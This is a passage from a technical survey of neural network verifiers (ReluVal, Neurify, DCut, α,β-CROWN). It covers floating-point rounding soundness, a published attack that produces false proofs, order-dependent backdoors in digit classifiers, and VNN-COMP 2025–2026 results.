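| DPNeurifyFV | 45 | 133 | 2 | 52.73 |
| without fresh variables | 45 | 124 | 11 | 1,390.86 |
| without its rule for splitting inputs | 45 | 132 | 3 | 345.75 |
| with NeuroDiff's rule for fresh variables | 45 | 133 | 2 | 76.42 |
| testing only the midpoint of each box | 45 | 133 | 2 | 66.26 |

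Fresh variables made the largest difference. The tool solved 178 tasks in under a minute with them and 169 in about 23 minutes without them. These total times must exclude undecided tasks, because two timeouts alone would take 120 seconds. The 26-fold difference in time therefore understates the benefit, since it leaves out the nine additional tasks the tool failed to solve without fresh variables.

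Choosing the variables more carefully mattered much less. NeuroDiff's rule solved the same number of tasks but took about 45% longer. The cap of 20 variables may also have applied to that version, which would have limited the harm from using too many.

The comparison with ZoPE suggests that other ways of tracking hidden neurons work about as well. DPNeurifyFV was almost four times as fast as ZoPE, but it was slower without its own rule for splitting inputs. Its advantage over zonotopes therefore depends on its search method as well as its bounds. The test covers only networks with five inputs, where splitting inputs is practical and 20 extra variables per expression are computationally manageable.

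### Errors that remain when no neuron is repeated

Tracking hidden neurons cannot help if the error comes from a neuron that the network uses only once. In 2026, Hjort and Rezine gave an example that computes the larger of two inputs as

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

with x and y in [0, 1]. Neurify's upper line for the unstable neuron is (y − x + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the output never exceeds 1. A fresh variable, an error term or back-substitution would give the same bound.

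Repeatedly halving the input ranges never proves that the output is at most 1. One of the resulting boxes always contains the corner x = y = 1, where the unstable neuron's input is 0. If that box has sides of length δ, Neurify's upper bound on the output is 1 + δ/2, which is above 1 for any δ > 0.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, instead cuts the square along the line x = y. ReluVal's code can only analyze boxes, so DCut rotates the coordinates until the cut is parallel to one side of a box. It uses a linear solver to find the limits of the new box. For the half where y ≥ x, this box also contains points outside the original square, and the upper bound remains 1.5.

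DCut then returns to the original inputs but still treats the neuron as on in this half. The output becomes x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. In the other half, the neuron is off and the output is x.

A cut of this kind would also solve the example with two copies of r + 1. Where a is positive, r equals a, and elsewhere r is 0. The upper and lower lines for r therefore coincide on each side of the cut, so the two copies can't take different values.

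On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case involving property 3, it completed the proof with 64 verified subproblems, while ReluVal needed about 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because each cut requires calls to the linear solver.

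## Rounding errors and the soundness of the computed bounds

The soundness proofs for ReluVal and Neurify assume exact arithmetic, but both programs compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. These numbers have about seven significant decimal digits, and the processor normally rounds the result of each addition or multiplication to the nearest representable number. A computed upper bound can therefore fall slightly below the true maximum, and a tool that relies on this bound may report that it has proved a false property.

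Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of rounding with a neuron whose output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. If the arithmetic keeps only seven decimal places, both bounds become 0. Multiplying the output by a weight of 1,000 should give [0.00001, 0.00002], but the program computes [0, 0], which contains none of the true values.

An actual 32-bit floating-point number can store 10⁻⁸ because its exponent adjusts to small values, but the same loss occurs when 10⁻⁸ is added to a much larger number. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so adding 1 to either end of the neuron's interval gives exactly 1. If a later layer subtracts the 1 and multiplies by 1,000, the result is again [0, 0].

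### Outward rounding

The standard protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, adding 1 then gives [1, 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷]. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives about [0, 0.00012], which is wider than the true range but contains it.

In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues state that they round every new interval and symbolic interval outward. In the Neurify paper, they describe outward rounding "after every floating point computation". In both papers, they consider 32-bit numbers precise enough for the properties they tested and mention 64-bit numbers as an easy extension.

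Wang and colleagues also attribute false counterexamples from Reluplex to rounding. On ACAS Xu property 2, Reluplex reported violations for networks 4_2 and 5_3, but Wang and colleagues say these networks have none. They left both out of the comparison, so it covers 34 networks for this property instead of the original 36.

ReluVal and Neurify catch false counterexamples by running the network on each candidate input before they report a violation. There is no such simple check for a false proof, so the soundness of the bounds matters more for proofs.

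### Rounding a linear expression

Outward rounding is straightforward for a number but not for a linear expression, because rounding a coefficient up raises the expression where the corresponding input is positive and lowers it where that input is negative.

Suppose a neuron's exact upper expression is 0.1x, with x in [−1, 0], and the program rounds 0.1 up to 0.2. At x = −1 the expression falls from −0.1 to −0.2, so it is no longer an upper bound. Its maximum over [−1, 0] is still 0, so the neuron's numeric upper bound is still correct. But if the next layer subtracts x, the exact expression becomes −0.9x, with a maximum of 0.9, while the rounded one becomes −0.8x, with a maximum of 0.8, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

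For an input that is never positive, the program would have to round the upper expression's coefficient down. If the input can be positive or negative, neither rounding direction is safe. Pixel values that start at 0 avoid this problem, but the ACAS Xu inputs include angles that can be negative.

A sound remedy is to leave the rounded coefficient as it is and add a bound on the error to the constant term. Let âᵢ be the stored coefficient of input i, δᵢ a bound on its distance from the exact coefficient aᵢ, and mᵢ the largest absolute value of xᵢ in the box. Then

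aᵢxᵢ ≤ âᵢxᵢ + δᵢmᵢ

throughout the box. The program adds the sum of all δᵢmᵢ to the constant term of Eq_up and subtracts it from that of Eq_low, rounding outward each time. In the example, δ is 0.1 and m is 1, so the upper expression becomes 0.2x + 0.1. It equals the exact value of −0.1 at x = −1 and lies above 0.1x everywhere else in the box.

The correction is smaller if the program measures each input from the center of its range, as affine arithmetic does, because mᵢ is then the radius of that range. For x in [100, 101], this reduces m from 101 to 0.5.

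The program also needs a value for δᵢ. Leaving aside numbers too small for the format, each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The total error in a sum of n products is therefore at most roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. The factor n × 2⁻²⁴ is about 0.0003% with 50 neurons per layer and about 0.003% with 512. Computing the sums of absolute values takes additional matrix multiplications, but an ordinary fast library can do these.

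Another remedy is to store every coefficient as an interval, as Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic did in 1975. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, report that some verification frameworks account for rounding by keeping upper and lower rounding bounds, but most of the methods they surveyed ignored it.

Neurify's relaxation adds its own rounding step, because the program must compute the slope u/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 2, the slope is 2/3. Rounding it down to 0.66 makes the upper line reach only 1.98 at the right-hand end, where the ReLU equals 2. The program therefore has to round the upper line's slope up. The lower line is less sensitive to rounding, since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound.

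### What the programs do

Neurify's released program does less to account for rounding errors than its paper describes. According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, outward rounding is optional and applies only when the program computes concrete bounds from the symbolic expressions. The program does not round outward in the matrix multiplications that produce those expressions, so the bounds are not guaranteed to be sound.

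Rounding only the final result outward is not enough, because errors accumulate inside a long sum. For example, adding 1 a hundred times to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) in 32-bit arithmetic leaves it unchanged, because the next larger 32-bit number is 16,777,218 and each addition rounds back to 16,777,216. Moving the final result one step outward gives [16,777,215, 16,777,218], but the correct sum is 16,777,316.

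The ReluVal paper also leaves open how ReluVal rounds inside a matrix product and how it chooses the rounding direction for a coefficient whose input can be negative. Wang and colleagues used OpenBLAS for matrix multiplication in ReluVal too, and Henriksen and Lomuscio point out that such libraries usually don't support outward rounding of each operation.

Henriksen and Lomuscio kept Neurify's partial rounding as an option in VeriNet. They argue that it should solve much of the problem because rounding errors average out to about zero. That averaging makes large errors unlikely, but a formal proof has to cover the worst case.

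They rejected full outward rounding partly because they expected it to make the bounds too loose. For a digit network with 784 inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, they count about 200 million multiplications between the hidden layers. With an error of 10⁻⁸ each, they estimate that the bounds would move by around 2. This estimate adds up the errors of all 512 neurons. A single neuron's expression takes only about 400,000 of the multiplications, so its error would be about 0.004 if no input exceeds 1. Later layers can add these errors together again, however.

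### Wrong and missing answers

In the 2019 tests, Neurify gave one answer that exact arithmetic would have ruled out. On the digit network with 48 ReLUs, at ε = 2, it reported "underflow" for one image, meaning it had split every neuron without finding a proof or a counterexample. VeriNet found a counterexample for the same image. Henriksen and Lomuscio suspect limited precision and suggest that 64-bit numbers might have avoided the failure. Neurify failed to decide a case that its search should always decide, but it did not report a false proof.

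VeriNet and Neurify gave the same verdict in all 1,350 of Henriksen and Lomuscio's comparison tests. This is good evidence against large programming errors but weak evidence about rounding, because the two tools compute identical bounds before splitting and handle rounding the same way. Henriksen and Lomuscio also found incorrect split constraints in Neurify's convolutional code, which exact arithmetic would not have fixed.

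Neurify also depends on the linear solver lp_solve. If numerical error causes the solver to report a feasible case as infeasible, Neurify can miss a violation even if all its symbolic bounds are sound. ReluVal does not have this weakness because it uses no solver.

Jia and Rinard showed that someone can produce false proofs deliberately. They attacked MIPVerify, which uses the solver Gurobi, in three steps.

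1. Take an image that MIPVerify proves robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. They aimed for a point where reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find a permitted change to this image that brings the network as close as possible to a misclassification.
3. Change the pixels of the result at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, until the running network misclassifies it.

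The final image lies within the permitted range, so it contradicts MIPVerify's proof. This attack needs a property that holds by a tiny margin, and rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with a wide margin. An attacker who can also choose the network's weights has more freedom, which Jia and Rinard used to make CROWN return wrong results.

Some newer tools address these weaknesses. One is alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier still under development. According to its documentation, *ny* computes certified bounds on its own rounding errors, runs the network on every counterexample before reporting it, and uses no outside solver to reach a verdict.

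### The network that runs on real hardware

Outward rounding encloses the outputs of the mathematical network, which uses real numbers. The deployed network has rounding errors of its own, so its outputs may fall outside even perfect bounds on the mathematical network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the mathematical network and practically sound if it correctly bounds the deployed one. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

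The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

Suppose a verifier computes a neuron's sum by adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Every intermediate result is exact in this order, so outward rounding leaves the interval at [512, 512]. If the deployed network starts with 2⁵³ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the final result is 0. The verifier's interval then contains the exact sum but not the deployed network's result. If the verifier had also started with 2⁵³, it would have computed [0, 1,024], which contains both.

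Szász and colleagues used such sums to build backdoors into a digit network. A detector neuron computes the sum, and an unexpected result switches the network to wrong classifications, cutting its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. They ran the three order-based versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, machines with and without a GPU, and two batch sizes. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images.

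| Detector | Sum, with ω = 2⁵³ for 64-bit arithmetic | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 512 times 2/512, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω, with ω matched to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | 1 of 2 precisions | 10 of 10 |

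Changing only the number of images processed at once can trigger the Order 1 backdoor. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network misclassified almost every image when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally when it processed ten together. No environment triggered the Order 3 backdoor, although some orders of addition would. The verifiers' failure on Order 3 is therefore a gap in their guarantee rather than an observed malfunction.

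Szász and colleagues did not test ReluVal or Neurify, but the argument applies to symbolic intervals too. If a neuron's inputs are constants, its lower and upper expressions are also constants, and the program adds them in one particular order. The precision detector instead relies on the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the 32-bit result is 0 and the 64-bit result is 1. A 64-bit verifier computes exactly 1 and misses the 32-bit result, while correct outward rounding in 32-bit arithmetic gives [0, 2], which contains both.

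More precise arithmetic in the verifier therefore doesn't solve the problem. A verifier could instead add a second error allowance at each layer for the deployed network's own arithmetic. The earlier bound based on the number of terms would work, because it holds for every order of addition. For the Order 3 sum in 64-bit arithmetic, it allows an error of about 1,028 around the exact value of 512, so the range includes 0. The allowance is this large because the sum contains huge terms, and it would be far smaller with ordinary weights. However, the bound does not directly cover methods that rearrange the calculation more deeply, such as the fast Winograd algorithm for convolutions. Jia and Rinard expect that verifiers could also model such methods, but consider how effective this would be an open question.

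Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployed system. If the system always adds terms in the same known order, interval propagation is sound for that system when it uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. The 2026 paper *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* continues the work on deployed networks.

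## Use in later verifiers and standing today (2019–2026)

The leading tools in the latest verification competitions, which did not include ReluVal or Neurify, still combine bounds carried through the network with a search that splits the problem. They differ from the two 2018 tools in how they compute the bounds, what they split and what hardware they run on.

### ReluVal and Neurify as branch and bound

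Bunel and colleagues showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several verifiers with different origins all use branch and bound. This scheme expresses the property as a single output that must stay positive, then searches for that output's minimum over the input box. Any input the tool tests gives an upper bound on the minimum, and a relaxation of the network gives a lower bound. The search discards a subproblem once its lower bound is above zero, stops if a tested input gives a negative output, and splits the remaining subproblems.

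A verifier of this kind has to choose what to split and how to compute bounds. Bunel and colleagues built two methods from the comparison, BaBSB and BaBSR, which are both in the table.

| Method | What it splits | How it ranks the candidates | How it computes bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | inputs | output gradient times width | symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | neurons | output gradient | relaxed symbolic intervals, then a linear solver |
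| Reluplex | neurons | how often it has repaired them | linear constraints, checked by simplex |
| Planet | neurons | no ranking | triangle relaxation and a linear solver |
| BaBSB | inputs | estimated gain in the bound | triangle relaxation and a linear solver |
| BaBSR | neurons | estimated gain in the bound | triangle relaxation and a linear solver |

The entry for Neurify's bounds differs from the description by Bunel and colleagues, who write that Neurify calls a linear solver "instead of computing symbolic interval bounds". Neurify does both, according to its own paper. Kern and colleagues also describe the relaxation as propagating symbolic bounds. The distinction matters for running time because Neurify's linear programs have variables only for the network's inputs, while those in BaBSB and BaBSR also have variables for the hidden neurons.

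To choose which input to split, BaBSB computes a quick bound on both halves of the box for every input and picks the input whose worse half has the best bound. In the aircraft example, where the output must not exceed 20, naive intervals can provide the quick bounds. Splitting y gives upper bounds of 16 and 20, and splitting x gives 20 and 21, so BaBSB picks y, as ReluVal's smear value does. This takes two bound computations per input, which becomes slow for images.

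BaBSR applies the same idea to neurons. It scores each unstable neuron by combining the gap in the neuron's relaxation, weighted by the neuron's effect on the output, with an estimate of how splitting the neuron would change the bias's contribution. A single backward pass scores them all.

### Independent tests of the two strategies

On 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and a two-hour limit, Reluplex solved 79.26%, while BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour. The test did not include ReluVal, but Bunel and colleagues' comparison of simpler methods supports splitting inputs, as ReluVal does. Always halving the widest input worked about as well as splitting neurons in order, and choosing the input by estimated gain cut the number of subproblems about tenfold.

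They did include Neurify in a test on handwritten digits, using a network with two convolutional layers and 1,226 ReLUs. The test used only properties that a mixed-integer solver could decide within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, Neurify timed out on every property, as did Reluplex, Planet and a method that recomputed all the bounds by linear programming after each neuron split. BaBSR did better than the mixed-integer solver.

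The result is weaker evidence against Neurify's relaxation than it looks. Bunel and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 255. In its own tests on a larger convolutional network, Neurify left 90 of 100 images undecided at a change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The network in the later test was specially trained for robustness, which makes proofs possible at larger changes. But Neurify's released program never split neurons in convolutional layers, so the failure may come from the search as much as from the bounds.

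The synthetic TwinStream networks test verifiers on layers whose neurons depend strongly on each other. Methods that split inputs came last, even though these networks have only 5 to 25 inputs, so a small number of inputs is not enough reason to prefer input splitting. The earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows the same weakness.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter, reports that no verifier is best in every case and that the best ones complement one another. It compares tools by how much each adds to a collection of others. Its measures include the marginal contribution, which is the gain from adding a tool to all the rest, and the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding it over every order in which the tools could be added. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many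 cases that the other did not.

### From Neurify to α,β-CROWN

Bunel and colleagues identified linear programming as the main bottleneck. On their smaller digit network each linear program took 0.17 seconds, and on a network with 4,804 ReLUs it took several seconds, so the search could make few splits before time ran out. They suggested using graphics processors (GPUs) to compute tight bounds quickly.

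α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, works this way. It builds on CROWN, the back-substitution method that generalized Fast-Lin. Shiqi Wang, the first author of both the ReluVal and Neurify papers, was also first author of the paper on β-CROWN and a co-author of those on α-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, all of which are components of the tool. The connection to the 2018 work is therefore partly personal, but the newer methods also address two specific weaknesses in Neurify.

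One weakness is the fixed slope λ of the lower line at an unstable ReLU. In the earlier example with one unstable neuron, the upper bound on f was 2 − λ for one version of the network and 2 + λ for the other, so no single slope was best for both. α-CROWN adjusts λ by gradient descent on the upper bound, which raises λ to 1 in the first version and lowers it to 0 in the second, giving exact bounds of 1 and 2.

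In a large network, the gradient steps may not reach the best combination of slopes, but they can stop at any time because every combination along the way gives a sound bound. α-CROWN also adjusts the bounds on hidden neurons, which determine the size of each relaxation.

Neurify's other weakness is its reliance on a linear solver after a split. β-CROWN instead adds the split's constraint to the bound, multiplied by an adjustable number β that is never negative. Take the same example in the case where x ≤ y, so that the unstable neuron is off and f = x − 1. Over the whole box, with x in [1, 3] and y in [0, 2], this expression reaches 2. Since y − x is never negative in this case, adding β(y − x) cannot make the upper bound too low:

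f ≤ x − 1 + β(y − x) = (1 − β)x + βy − 1.

The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 2 − β when 0 ≤ β ≤ 1 and β when β > 1. The best choice is β = 1, which cancels x and leaves y − 1, with a maximum of 1. Neurify's solver finds the same answer, but β-CROWN needs only the formula for the maximum of a linear expression over a box, which a GPU can evaluate for many subproblems at once.

Among later additions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS tighten the bounds further with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxed region without removing any behavior of the real network. GenBaB extends the splitting to functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can still pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

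### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on rented machines of equal cost. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that the team behind α,β-CROWN won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. The team won again in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and in 2026.

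The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 verification problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organizers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Bounds | Search |
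|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | back-substitution with adjustable slopes | splits inputs or neurons |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | several methods, including zonotopes and adjustable slopes | branch and bound on a GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | zonotopes | splits inputs on small networks, neurons on larger ones |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | bounds from an abstraction of the network | splits neurons and learns from failed combinations |
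| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | star sets and zonotopes | refines in stages, up to exact analysis |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | zonotopes | splits inputs and neurons together |

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. Vibecheck decided 3,108, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had built it in only two months, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The eight highest-ranked tools all used a machine with a GPU, while ReluVal and Neurify were written for ordinary processors.

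None of the leading tools is described as propagating a lower and an upper expression in the inputs forward through the network. The closest methods still in use are zonotopes and star sets. A star set adds linear constraints on a zonotope's noise symbols. Symbolic intervals are still used mainly in research on search strategies, such as Hjort and Rezine's DCut from 2026, which builds on ReluVal's code.

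Verifiers still regularly split inputs. PyRAT does so on small networks, with its own rule for choosing which input to split. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. It works with either kind of split. Kaulen and colleagues repeat the developers' statement that it cut both problem size and running time by over 50% on networks that certify the stability of a control system.

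### ACAS Xu in 2026

The 2026 competition used 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Three tools decided all 186. The results of two of the weaker entrants help separate the effect of better bounds from that of splitting.

| Tool | Bounds | Splitting | Proved, of 139 | Violations found, of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | back-substitution with adjustable slopes | none | 54 | 38 |
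| Agate | naive intervals | inputs | 85 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes | inputs and neurons | 137 | 47 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | inputs or neurons | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | several methods | branch and bound on a GPU | 139 | 47 |
| α,β-CROWN | back-substitution with adjustable slopes | inputs or neurons | 139 | 47 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal program that computes bounds once and never splits. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, combines naive intervals with input splitting, which is the baseline method that ReluVal improved on in 2018. Agate proved only three of the 45 cases on property 1, even with a GPU. It reported zero violations because a programming error made its counterexamples invalid. The comparison is rough because these are different programs, but it suggests that neither good bounds nor splitting is enough on its own for these networks.

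The totals below combine the individual times in the report by Ladner and colleagues for comparison with the 2018 results. They cover the same networks as the original tests and assume that the problems follow the networks' numbering, which fits the pattern of violations.

| Property | Networks | ReluVal, 2018 (s) | Neurify, 2018 (s) | PyRAT, 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 14,603 | 459 | about 73 |
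| 2 | 34 | 117,243 | 16,492 | about 46 |
| 3 | 42 | 19,019 | 601 | about 51 |

PyRAT's times appear to leave out startup, which takes 7.5 seconds per run. Including it would raise the total for property 1 to about 410 seconds, not far below Neurify's. Much of the apparent progress since Neurify on properties 1 and 3 therefore depends on whether startup time is counted. PyRAT was also run on a machine with a GPU.

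The improvement on property 2 is far too large to come from startup time alone. This property fails on nearly all the networks, and α,β-CROWN found most of the violations in about a third of a second each. ReluVal tested only the midpoints of its boxes, whereas several current tools search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. SuperSimple's search, which follows the gradient from a starting input, found 38 of the 47 violations without splitting.

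Reluplex had reported that networks 4_2 and 5_3 violate property 2, and Wang and colleagues attributed both reports to rounding errors. If the problems in the 2026 competition follow the networks' numbering, several tools proved the property on 4_2, as Wang and colleagues maintained, but the competition recorded a violation on 5_3. The organizers check counterexamples by running the network on them, so Reluplex was probably right about 5_3, although tiny differences in rounding can still affect borderline cases.

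### Harder networks

ACAS Xu no longer separates the best tools, so researchers have looked for harder problems. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs.

The identity s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) shows how such a rewrite can loosen the bounds. Suppose s ranges over [−1, 1]. A network that passes s on directly needs no relaxation. After the rewrite, Neurify bounds ReLU(s) between s/2 and s/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−s) between −s/2 and −s/2 + 1/2. Their difference lies between s − 1/2 and s + 1/2, so the computed range grows from [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1.5], although the function has not changed.

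In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, which included some original networks as well as rewritten ones. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52. Extra unstable neurons therefore still hinder some tools, but a strong search can overcome them at this scale.

Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify are even harder for verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks with a method based partly on interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. For one network that classified 85.37% of images correctly, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. Because of these timeouts, the true share of robust images could be between about 60% and 75%. On 60 of these problems selected for the competition, α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck decided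 33, and no other tool decided more than 20.

### What a competition verdict is worth

The competition can award a point for a correct verdict that the tool has not proved. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation near the extremes. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but the competition still credited it with 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

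False proofs are also hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. One benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, leaves out most cases with known counterexamples, and its designers warn, as Kaulen and colleagues report, that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties in this benchmark held, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT ranked tenth overall and lost points for errors elsewhere, so its result on this benchmark needs confirmation.

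SoundnessBench addresses the problem with networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and their tool's only penalty in the 2026 main track came from it. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the same benchmark. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

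Rounding is still a concern. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but do not claim this for GPUs. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "violation" just outside the permitted box, and both answers could count as correct. The organizers therefore tightened the rules in 2026, and a counterexample must now lie exactly within the input limits.

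### Properties that involve several networks

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff needed special algorithms to compare two networks, partly because standard verification formats described a single network. VNN-LIB 2.0, introduced for the 2026 competition, can also express properties of several networks or of several runs of the same network.

A second track tested this ability on ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 problems that apparently compare networks of the same structure, while PyRAT decided 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Another 50 problems test whether outputs are monotone, the condition under which ReluVal could replace an input's range with its endpoints. Four tools found violations in all 50. PyRAT's developers credit its results on such problems to zonotopes that track relations between the inputs and networks.
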